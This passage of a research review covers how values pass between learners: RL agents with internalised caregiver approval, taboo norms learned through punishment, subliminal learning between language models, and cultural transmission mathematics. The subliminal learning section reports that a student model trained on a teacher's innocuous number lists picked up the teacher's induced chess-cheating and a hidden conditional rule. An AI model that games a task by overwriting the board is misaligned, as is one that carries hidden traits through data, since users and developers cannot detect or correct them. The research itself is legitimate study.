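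The paper presents this as a framework and does not test it. The framework also seems incomplete. If agents tend to copy the majority, imitation should slow a change in values only until about half the population has switched, and then speed it up.

### Approval as an internal reward

Praise or scolding accompanies much of what children learn to value. But if a reinforcement learner's reward is approval, the behaviour it learns should fade once the person who approves has left.

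In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) reproduced the problem in a simulation. An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. Whenever the agent reached the green square, a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4, enough to make a trip of eight steps worthwhile. The agent learned to go to the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. The agent kept learning, and because walking now brought only penalties, its success rate soon fell to zero.

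Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution was a second neural network, trained while the caregiver was present to predict how much approval each action would bring. When the caregiver left, the prediction took the place of the approval:

utility = *R*ₑ + *P* × *R*ₛ + (1 − *P*) × *R*ᵢ

*R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, *R*ₛ is the caregiver's approval, and *R*ᵢ is the predicted approval. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. An agent with this internal reward kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

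The experimenters also raised agents in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let them learn in grids with five. Agents with the internal reward did significantly better than agents whose policy was frozen at the end of their upbringing. The agents with the internal reward did not differ significantly from agents that still had a caregiver, although with ten runs per group a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Predicting approval is easier than knowing how to earn it, because it requires judging a single action rather than a whole route. An agent can therefore recognise the goal in an unfamiliar grid and learn the route by itself.

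This is the clearest case of a transmitted value among the mechanisms discussed so far. The agent acquired a new term in its reward function, which kept guiding its learning in new surroundings without a caregiver. But the result depends on the programmers deciding in advance that predicted approval would count as much as actual approval.

Learners can also acquire a distorted version of the caregiver's values. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the usual data, the agents' internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but they visited the green square less often. Some agents walked in loops that the faulty network scored highly. They were pursuing what they had come to value, which no longer matched what the caregiver had wanted. Each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the network's error about tenfold. They infer that a learner is ready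 for independence when the drawbacks of further upbringing would outweigh the benefit of extra accuracy. They did not let their learners become caregivers. If they had, an agent with a faulty internal reward would presumably have approved of the wrong things, and its own pupils would have started with those distorted values.

In a last experiment, the learner could move a boulder that blocked another agent's path, and the caregiver approved when the other agent reached its goal. Learners with the internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it would be more natural to praise a child at the moment it moves the boulder. If the caregiver had approved at that moment, their agent would have learned to value moving boulders, whether or not that helped anyone.

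### Norms learned from punishment

Groups also teach through punishment. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed eight reinforcement learners in a world full of berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. Starting a hundred time steps after an agent ate one, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay was so long that agents left to themselves never learned which colour of berry caused the loss.

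In another version of the world, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the others could see but it could not. Every agent could fire a beam, which lowered its own score by 20 points and its target's by 35. If the target was marked by the colour change, the attacker also gained 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third version also made a harmless berry taboo, which was a "silly rule".

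An agent gains 4 points for eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if another agent punishes it. Breaking the rule therefore loses points on average once others punish more than about one violation in nine. Agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to comply. In the data, punishments of marked agents accordingly rose at first, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. The pointless taboo gave agents more practice in punishing. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, and they spent less time poisoned.

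The group gained from the silly rule only in the middle of training. Each punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, and a group that avoids a harmless berry gives up food. The paper, published as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, therefore supports the limited claim that a pointless rule can help a group learn an important one, but continues to harm the group afterward.

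Köster and colleagues came close to testing for a transmitted value. At various points in training, they put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry and nobody to punish them. Agents from the worlds with taboos were slow to approach a forbidden berry, even the harmless one, so their compliance persisted in a new setting without enforcement.

However, the agents could not learn while they were in the room. If they had learned there, they would have earned 4 points for every harmless berry without punishment, and their avoidance would probably have faded, as the walk to the green square did in agents without an internal reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes judging whether someone holds a norm as an end by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. The only reward Köster's agents got for complying was avoiding punishment, so on this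 measure they had learned a rule without coming to value it.

The experimenters fixed the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the norms could not change. The simulation also leaves out other ways norms spread or break down, such as copying someone who breaks a rule and prospers.

### Subliminal learning in language models

Language models increasingly learn from text that other models have written. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can carry a preference even when it seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

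1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal as its own, but how often depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights. Other students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex the change can be. At the lowest rank, the student named cats 87% of the time.

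Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaks at middle ranks and disappears when all the weights can change. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the effect weakened steadily as rank rose. They estimate that training all the weights needs far more data to produce the effect. Other ways of restricting how much a student changes also strengthened the effect, so it is not peculiar to LoRA. Feng and colleagues suspect that these restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its numbers than memorising them.

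#### The role of a shared base model

In Cloud's experiments, a love of owls did not pass between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind this, which is that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it learns to match the teacher's output, whatever that output is about.

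Tang and colleagues tested the idea on small models whose history they could control. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their own controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
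| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these results were statistically significant, so a shared base model is not necessary, but the effect is usually small without one. That may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. For example, a Qwen student of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

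The advantage of a shared base also depends on what the student receives. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, pairs from the same model no longer did consistently better than other pairs. In that set-up, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to larger ones but picked up little from them.

Part of the signal lies in how often a teacher produces each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, their Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the original effect. OLMo models showed only 5–36%, so most of the signal in their case must lie in the order of the numbers.

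#### A preference or a quirk?

A student in these experiments never interacts with its teacher, so the preference persists without the teacher. The evidence on whether it carries over to new situations is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that students also mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story. But Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, can remove the preference, in which case it is hardly a lasting disposition. They trained one set of students under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". Under that prompt, 97.9% of the students' answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, compared with 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

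Naming a favourite animal also doesn't involve pursuing anything. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a trait that shows up in actions. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They then had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training and at most 7.3% for students of teachers not made to cheat. Training on lists of numbers had changed the students' behaviour in a very different task. The students may have become more willing to cheat rather than acquired a new goal, since winning was already the point of the game.

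Skills and rules can pass through the same channel as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and a student that saw only the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting them. Another student partly learned a rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, doing so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences also pass between models that work with images. In each case, checking the training text for the trait would not have stopped it from spreading. A developer who trains a new model on the output of an older, related model may therefore pass on values that no one chose to teach.

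## Whose values are copied, and how fast they spread

A young forager can copy the values of its mother, the best-fed adult, the chief, or the majority. Each of these ways of copying favours different values, and some of these ways eliminate almost any value that starts out rare.

Let *p* be the share of a population that holds value A, while everyone else holds B. Copying can change someone's value only when an A-holder and a B-holder meet, and at random such meetings are most common when the population is evenly split. Most of the rules for copying therefore have the same form:

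change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (advantage of A)

They differ in what gives A its advantage.

### Copying the successful

Suppose an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. Under the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics, it copies the peer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × gap))

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus its own. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, call *b* the intensity of selection. With *b* = 1, the agent copies a peer who is one point ahead 73% of the time and a peer who is one point behind 27% of the time. At *b* = 0 it tosses a coin whatever the payoffs, which leaves only random drift. At *b* = 5 it copies the peer who is one point ahead 99% of the time. Sometimes copying a less successful peer may be realistic: *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) cites evidence that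 a rule with some noise best describes how people imitate one another in problem-solving experiments.

In a large population, A's advantage is the chance that a B-holder copies an A-holder minus the chance of the reverse, or 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 in the example. If every agent makes one comparison per round and the gap stays at one point, A grows from 1% of the population to 50% in about ten rounds and reaches 99% after about twenty.

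The replicator equation, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, uses the payoff gap itself as the advantage. It agrees with the Fermi rule, apart from a constant factor, when *b* times the gap is small. For large gaps the Fermi rule levels off, because learners who already copy almost every time can't copy more often. A gap of ten points therefore spreads a value hardly any faster than a gap of five.

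The rule does not specify what counts as a payoff. Suppose one forager brings home three mouthfuls of berries each morning and another brings home five coins. If the berry-picker judges success by food, the coin-gatherer is three points behind, and the berry-picker copies it 5% of the time. If the berry-picker judges by coins, the coin-gatherer is five points ahead, and the berry-picker copies it 99% of the time. Learners who copy the successful may therefore reinforce the values they already use to recognise success.

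Copying also can't produce a value that nobody holds. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) adds a small probability that an agent switches at random, because otherwise the population gets stuck once everyone is alike.

### Copying the common and the prestigious

Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity can be built from a learner who looks at three randomly chosen elders. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner would side with the majority two-thirds of the time, while a conformist does so with probability (2 + *D*)/3. At *D* = 0 there is no bias, and at *D* = 1 the learner always follows the majority. Adding up the possible trios gives

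*p′* = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

A's advantage is now *D*(2*p* − 1). When *D* is positive, A has an advantage only if more than half the population holds it. With *D* = 0.5, a 60% majority grows to 62.4% in one generation and passes 90% in the eighth. A value held by 1% of the population falls to 0.51% in the first generation and keeps roughly halving in each one after that. When *D* is negative, learners favour the minority value and the population moves towards an even split.

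Jansson uses a different formula for conformity, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on its popularity raised to a power α. At α = 2, a 60% majority attracts 69% of learners, and a value held by 1% attracts about one in ten thousand learners. In the restaurant simulation, one restaurant came to dominate the evening only when the power was above 1.

Prestige bias depends on who holds a value. Suppose learners choose whom to copy in proportion to prestige, and a village of 100 adults has a chief who counts for as much as 20 ordinary people. The weights add up to 119, so a new value of the chief's reaches about 17% of the next generation. The same value in an ordinary villager reaches less than 1%. If everyone who holds A has *w* times the usual influence, then

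*p′* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 3, A's share rises from 1% to 2.9%. A keeps spreading at this pace only if its new holders are also prestigious. If the next chief holds B, prestige helps B spread instead.

*Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a model by Carvalho and Sacks in which a leader tries to shape a community's values by first forming a small, extreme club. The club's active members are more visible and prestigious than other people, so they have a disproportionate influence on what the community learns. The leader can also provoke discrimination against the whole community, which shields the club from outside pressure. In the model, this strategy fails when several clubs compete.

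Prestige can favour one value while conformity favours another. Jansson gives a model of two competing languages in which speakers switch at a rate that depends on a language's status and on its share of speakers raised to the power α. The model fits historical data on Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and Quechua well. Applied to values, with α = 2 and a status of 0.8 for the new value and 0.2 for the old one, it implies that the new value spreads only if more than 20% of people already hold it. Below that level, it dies out despite its higher status.

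### Parents who try harder when they are outnumbered

The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier asked why minorities often keep their values for generations. In Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, each parent has one child and tries to pass on its own preference. A parent with preference *a* succeeds with probability *d_a*. Otherwise the child copies a random member of the parent's generation. If *q* is the share of the population with preference *a*, then:

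- a child of an *a*-parent acquires *a* with probability *d_a* + (1 − *d_a*)*q*;
- a child of a *b*-parent acquires *a* with probability (1 − *d_b*)*q*.

Weighting these by the shares of parents, *q* and 1 − *q*, and simplifying gives

*q′* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*d_a* − *d_b*)

For example, if *q* = 0.2, *d_a* = 0.5 and *d_b* = 0.3, the share rises to 0.232. With fixed success rates, as in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's original model, the preference with the higher rate spreads to the whole population.

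Bisin and Verdier let parents choose how hard to try to pass on their values. Suppose that the effort needed to succeed with probability *d* lowers a parent's payoff by *d*²/2, and that an *a*-parent gains Δ*V_a* from having an *a*-child instead of a *b*-child. The parent's effort matters only if the child would otherwise have picked up *b* from society, which has probability 1 − *q*. The best choice for an *a*-parent is therefore *d_a* = (1 − *q*)Δ*V_a*, and for a *b*-parent it is *d_b* = *q*Δ*V_b*. The table uses Δ*V_a* = 0.6 and Δ*V_b* = 0.4.

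| Share with *a* | *d_a* | *d_b* | Share in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.594 | 0.004 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 14.5% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 87.3% |

Parents in a small minority try harder to pass on their preference than parents in a large majority, whose children will probably pick it up from society anyway. Each preference therefore grows when it is rare, and the share of the population holding *a* settles at Δ*V_a*/(Δ*V_a* + Δ*V_b*), here 60%. Much of the parents' effort is wasted because the two groups' efforts partly cancel out. When 10% of the population holds *a*, the *b*-parents could stop trying and the *a*-parents could cut their success rate from 0.54 to 0.50, and the next generation would have the same mix of preferences.

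The result depends on family and society being substitutes. In a variant that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort succeeds only if the first outsider the child meets shares the parent's preference. Minority parents' effort then seldom succeeds, so they try less. With the same figures as before, *a* dies out if it starts below 40% and takes over if it starts above that.

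Mistaken beliefs about group size can also eliminate a minority, as Della Lena and Panebianco showed in a model reviewed by Bisin and Verdier. Suppose only 1% of the population holds *a*, but *a*-parents think their group is half the population and so put less effort into passing on their value. Meanwhile, *b*-parents think their own group is only 20% and put in more effort. Effort is then 0.30 for *a* and 0.32 for *b*, so *a* keeps shrinking.

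A mix of values may be stable even though the groups holding them dislike each other. Another model in the review has left-wing, right-wing and moderate families. If the left and right each dislike the other at least twice as much as they dislike the moderates, the moderates disappear. Leaders who want followers have a reason to encourage this dislike, since stronger dislike (a higher Δ*V_a*) raises the share of *a*.

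All these models assume that a child takes on a whole preference from one person. A child's reward coefficient could instead be a blend of several people's. Suppose half the foragers have a coin coefficient of 0.2 and half have 1, and each child takes the midpoint between its parent's coefficient and the population average of 0.6. The two groups move to 0.4 and 0.8, then to 0.5 and 0.7, and eventually become almost identical. A single forager with a coefficient of 1 among 99 with 0.2 raises the average only to 0.208, and within a few generations its descendants barely differ from their neighbours.

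### Do parents want children like themselves?

The parents in Bisin and Verdier's model make an effort because of "imperfect empathy". They care about their children and can predict what a child with either preference would choose, but they judge that choice by their own preferences. Suppose a forager scores the bushes at 3 and the coin road at 1. It foresees that a coin-loving child will go to the road and counts this as a loss of 2, even though the child would score the road at 5.

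In a companion paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) argue that the preferences parents pass on depend crucially on the kind of altruism that motivates them. The foragers show how. With perfect empathy, each parent would use the child's own score and prefer a coin-loving child, who gets 5, to a berry-loving one, who gets 3. All parents would then push in the same direction, and the population would become uniform. If parents gave equal weight to their own score and the child's, the berry-loving parent would be indifferent, with 3 either way, and would stop trying. The coin-loving parent would still have a reason to try, so coin-lovers would again take over. (This treats one forager's points as comparable with another's, which is doubtful because the scale is largely arbitrary.)

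*Motivated by Others' Preferences?* (Hofmeier and Neuber, 2019) tested how people weigh their own preferences and another person's when deciding whether to help that person. The 146 participants first stated how much they would pay to avoid eating dried insects and worms. They then learned how much others would pay, and decided how much of their own money to spend on sparing them. Participants spent more when the other person was more disgusted and when they were more disgusted themselves. Each kind of disgust also strengthened the effect of the other. These results support a partial form of imperfect empathy, though among strangers rather than between parents and children.

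*Parental Paternalism and Patience* (Kiessling, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) poses a more serious problem for the premise. In experiments with 610 families in rural Bangladesh, parents and children aged 6 to 16 divided tokens worth money between an earlier and a later date, with a bonus for waiting. On average, both groups took 67% of their tokens early. They were especially impatient when the early payment was due that day, a tendency economists call present bias. Parents also stated what they wanted their children to choose, and 55% were willing to pay to overrule the child's decision.

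On average, the parents' choices for their children showed about half the present bias of the children's own choices. The parents who paid to interfere passed on less of their own impatience than other parents did, and their children were less present-biased. Parents who made the greatest effort were apparently trying to raise children more patient than themselves, whereas in the model, effort makes children resemble their parents. The study doesn't prove that interfering caused the difference, since the parents who interfered also differed from the others in other ways, such as how important they thought patience was.

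Later models relax the premise. Doepke and Zilibotti (2014), in *Parenting with Style*, assume that parents combine ordinary altruism with paternalism. In the model of Giavazzi and colleagues, which Bisin and Verdier also review, minority parents can care about how useful a trait will be in the child's working life. Whether the minority assimilates then depends on the size of these benefits at work, the burden of assimilation on the child, and how altruistic the parents are.

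### Norms as a term in the utility function

Parents and neighbours also pass on norms. An agent that has internalised a norm follows it as an end in itself, even when nobody is watching. One simple way to write this is

utility = material payoff + *n* × (1 if the agent follows the norm, 0 if not)

If following the norm lowers an agent's material payoff by 1 point and *n* is 1.5, the agent still follows it. Peers who copy according to material payoff would then copy the norm only 27% of the time at *b* = 1, so it should decline unless something else supports it.

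The economist Herbert Gintis suggested such a support in his 2003 paper *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*. He argued that what evolves is a general capacity to internalise whatever norms one's elders teach. Suppose they teach ten norms. Nine of them, such as keeping clean and working steadily, each gain the follower 1 point, but the tenth, helping strangers, loses them 3. Someone who internalises all ten ends up 6 points ahead of someone who can't internalise any, so the capacity spreads and the tenth norm spreads with it. The argument works only if learners can't easily pick and choose, because someone who adopted only the nine useful norms would gain 9 points. It also doesn't explain why norms that disadvantage their followers should help anyone else, since a harmful norm could spread in the same way. Gintis relied on competition between groups to explain that.

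In a 2017 paper, *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated how the capacity to internalize norms evolves. Agents decided whether to contribute to a group effort and whether to punish those who did not. The weight of norms in an agent's utility started at zero and could evolve. It rose under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when the group's norm was to punish free riders than when it was only to contribute. Most agents ended up with intermediate weights. In some runs, a small minority would make extreme sacrifices for the group no matter how much they lost, and others ignored norms altogether. A population can therefore share a norm while its members differ greatly in how much they will give up for it.

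### Contents that are easy to pass on

Some values spread because they are easy to remember or repeat. "Share equally" is easier to remember than "share according to effort, with a tenth set aside for the old". Suppose 5% of learners who hear the long rule pass on the short one, and 1% of those who hear the short rule pass on the long one. If *p* is the share with the short rule, then

*p′* = 0.99*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

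This expression lacks the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the short rule can appear even if nobody holds it. Its share rises from zero to 5% in one generation and ends up at 83% from any starting point. This happens even if nobody prefers the rule and its holders are neither successful nor prestigious. Researchers call this kind of end point a cultural attractor.

Language models are convenient for studying content bias. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of models communicated in an artificial language that began with random words, and slowly made it more regular. In one vocabulary from the paper, nearly all words for one object end in "-su", those for two objects in "-pepi" and those for three in "-pitite".

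Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 language-model agents. The first agent received a human-written text, and each later agent received only the previous agent's output. All the agents in a chain were told to do the same thing, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers ran 1,800 chains, using six models, these three instructions, 20 starting texts and five repetitions. After every step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

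To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain leads to a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*). The strength of the attractor is 1 − |*s*|, so it is greatest when the starting text has no effect on the final text.

Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed point. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to near zero. Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it, so the models' own tendencies had more effect when the task gave them more freedom. The end points also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. These patterns held with 100 starting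 texts and with reworded instructions.

The result of a single step often predicted the end of the chain poorly. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic by the ninth generation.

The chains are good evidence of content bias without selection, because each text had exactly one successor and none could be copied more than another. An attractor strength near 1 means that a chain's final text no longer depends on its starting text, but the final texts could still vary widely. With the Llama 3 models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, and a straight-line fit can place its single attractor between them. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and it measured the style of texts rather than anything the agents pursued. A written principle handed from one model to the next would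 undergo the same kind of rewording, but Perez and colleagues did not test one.

### The fate of a rare new value

The table applies each rule to a value that 1% of a population holds, using the figures from the examples.

| Rule | Share after one round | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the successful, value pays 1 point more | 1.5% | Takes over |
| Copy the successful, value pays 1 point less | 0.5% | Dies out |
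| Conformity, *D* = 0.5 | 0.5% | Dies out unless it passes 50% |
| Prestige, holders have triple influence | 2.9% | Takes over if its holders stay prestigious |
| Parental effort, family and society as substitutes | 1.6% | Settles at 60% |
| Parental effort that needs a matching outsider | Just under 1% | Dies out unless it passes 40% |
| Easier to pass on | 5.9% | Settles at 83% |

The exact figures depend on the chosen parameters, but the direction of change when a value is rare mostly doesn't. Conformity with a positive *D* always hinders a rare value, and parental effort of the first kind always helps it. Copying successful or prestigious agents can help or hinder it, depending on who holds the value and what learners count as success.

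Real learners probably mix these rules, and a mixture can block a value that one of the rules alone would spread. If the advantages from success and conformity add up, with a payoff lead of 1 point and *D* = 0.5, a very rare value has a net advantage of 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04, so it declines even though its holders do better than everyone else. It starts to spread only above about 4% of the population. In a group of twenty, a single holder is 5%, though bad luck could still eliminate the value. In a group of a thousand, about forty agents would have to adopt the value before copying began to spread it.

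## Selection, altered copying and chance as causes of change

A population's average value can fall because agents with high values leave fewer copies, because the copies differ from the originals, or by chance. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of who leaves copies from the effect of inaccurate copying. Chance has to be treated separately because in a small population it can look just like selection.

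### The Price equation

Let *v* be a parent's value, *w* its number of offspring, and Δ*v* the average difference between its offspring's value and its own. Then

change in mean *v* = Cov(*w*, *v*) / mean(*w*) + E(*w* × Δ*v*) / mean(*w*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *v*), is the average of *w* × *v* minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if parents with high values tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. E means the average over all parents. The covariance term is the change due to selection, and the other term is the change due to altered copying, which Gardner (2020) calls transmission in *Price's equation made clear*.

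Take four foragers with different coin coefficients, each of whom alters the coefficient a little, or not at all, before passing it on.

| Parent | Coefficient | Offspring | Alteration | Coefficient of each offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | +0.02 | 0.42 |

The parents' mean coefficient is 0.30, and they have two offspring each on average.

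- **Selection.** Multiplying each coefficient by the number of offspring gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, with an average of 0.55. The product of the averages is 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. The covariance is therefore −0.05, and dividing by 2 gives −0.025.
- **Altered copying.** Multiplying each alteration by the number of offspring gives −0.06, 0, 0 and +0.02, with an average of −0.01. Dividing by 2 gives −0.005.

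The two terms add up to −0.03. Counting the offspring directly confirms this, since their eight coefficients add up to 2.16 and average 0.27.

Gardner notes that the covariance also equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating offspring to values, multiplied by the variance of the values. In this example, each increase of 0.1 in the coefficient goes with one fewer offspring. If the values do not vary, the selection term is zero, which is consistent with Lewontin's first condition.

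The −0.005 term is negative only because A, who lowered the coefficient, had three offspring, while D, who raised it, had one. The four alterations cancel out, so the parents did not lower the coefficient on average. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* derives the Price equation as a version of the product rule from calculus, in which a total changes because the shares change and because the values change. Either the shares or the values can change first, and the two orders can give different splits. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) relates fitness to the offspring's values and takes an unweighted average of the alterations. With these four parents, that version attributes the whole −0.03 to selection. The choice of version matters for RULE, in which the mothers who raise the coin coefficient have fewer young. Price's version counts the resulting fall as altered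 copying, although it comes from a difference in births.

### The same trend from different causes

In genetic evolution, altered copying usually causes almost no change on average, because DNA copying is accurate and mutations have no consistent direction. A steady trend is therefore evidence of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that this inference fails for culture, because people misremember, simplify and improve what they learn, and they do so in consistent directions.

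Nettle illustrated this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner picked up a style from five singers of the previous generation. The trait was a song's complexity, meaning how unpredictable it was. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them accurately on average. In another, learners chose their models at random but made the songs slightly simpler as they learned them. In the last, singers with complex songs attracted more learners because they had more prestige, but the learners forgot so many of the surprising turns that songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, even though selection caused the fall in the first simulation and worked against it in the last.

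A few experiments isolate either selection or altered copying. In one cited by Nettle, the public chose among computer-generated tunes, so listeners could affect the music through their choices but not their memories. In another, people passed rhythms along chains, which allowed alteration without selection. In both, the music moved towards features common in human traditions. The language-model chains that Perez and colleagues ran also ruled out selection, so under the Price equation their whole shift in tone and length is due to altered copying.

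### Cultural fitness

Applying the equation to culture requires a substitute for the number of children. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (Claire El Mouden, Nettle and colleagues, 2014) uses cultural fitness, defined as a person's influence on the traits of the next cultural generation, so a teacher with no children can have high cultural fitness, and a hermit's parents may have very little.

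Cultural selection favours whatever raises cultural fitness, even if it lowers genetic fitness. Suppose half of 100 foragers love coins. Each coin-lover spends so much time in the village that it trains three apprentices but raises only one child. The other foragers each train one apprentice and raise three children. The next generation therefore has 200 members. If they learn their values from whoever trains them, 75% will love coins, compared with 25% if they learned from their parents. The average number of children per adult then drops from 2 to 1.5, although nobody has come to prefer a small family.

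According to Nettle, cultural selection spreads behaviour that raises genetic fitness if influential people tend to have more children than others. It spreads behaviour that lowers genetic fitness if becoming influential gets in the way of having children, as a career can in an industrial society. Nettle mentions this as a possible explanation for small families. El Mouden and colleagues add that the conflict should eventually lead to genetic selection for people who are harder to influence in harmful ways.

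Altered copying can also have the opposite effect. If people have inherited a taste for things that helped their ancestors survive, they will tend to alter what they learn to suit that taste. Culture then comes to include useful practices, but Nettle thinks this is due in large part to earlier genetic selection on the mind.

Cultural fitness is hard to measure in practice. Nettle imagines one researcher suggesting a theory to another, who drafts a paper, gets comments on it and revises the theory. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the parent of the other's view. Moral and political views often develop like this, through years of argument. Counting cultural descendants also becomes useless when everyone has been influenced a little by nearly everyone else. Simulations such as Bailey's avoid the problem because the programmer decides who inherits from whom.

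### An equation that makes no predictions

The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no observation could contradict it, and critics conclude that it is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer saying that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child who is new to football needs to know. In the same way, the equation defines selection for any population, which no model of a particular population can do. Nettle replies, more practically, that rewriting the change as a sum shows whether selection contributed to the falling average, which a record of the average does not show.

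These replies defend the equation as a definition and a method of accounting, but they do not turn it into an explanation. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which deals with a similar dispute about the evolution of altruism, argues that always being correct is too low a standard for a formula, since several rival formulas meet it. The paper argues that a formula's terms should also be meaningful, in that they separate the fixed features of a model from the current state of the population.

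For the four foragers, the figure of −0.025 describes only one generation. Predicting the next requires an assumption about how their world works, such as that a forager always has one fewer offspring for each extra 0.1 on the coefficient. This assumption could be false. If it is true, selection will lower the mean by another 0.027 in the next generation, when the coefficients are more spread out. If the coins turn out to be nourishing, like Bailey's vitamins, selection will raise the mean instead. In either case the prediction comes from the assumption about coins and offspring, and the equation is used only to calculate the result.

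### Luck inside the selection term

Rice points out that the Price equation is exact only in hindsight, once every parent's number of offspring is known. By then, chance has already affected the covariance. Suppose the coin coefficient has no effect on family size, and each of the eight offspring takes after a randomly chosen parent. The mean would still fall by 0.025 or more in about 23% of generations, so the selection term in the worked example is weak evidence of selection. With a thousand times as many parents and offspring, chance would typically move the mean by only 0.0008, and a fall of 0.025 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

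To remove luck from the selection term, Gardner defines fitness as the number of offspring a parent can expect, rather than the number it actually has. An observer can count only actual offspring, but experimenters can get around this by running a neutral condition, in which success does not affect who leaves copies. One recent market experiment with language-model agents did this.

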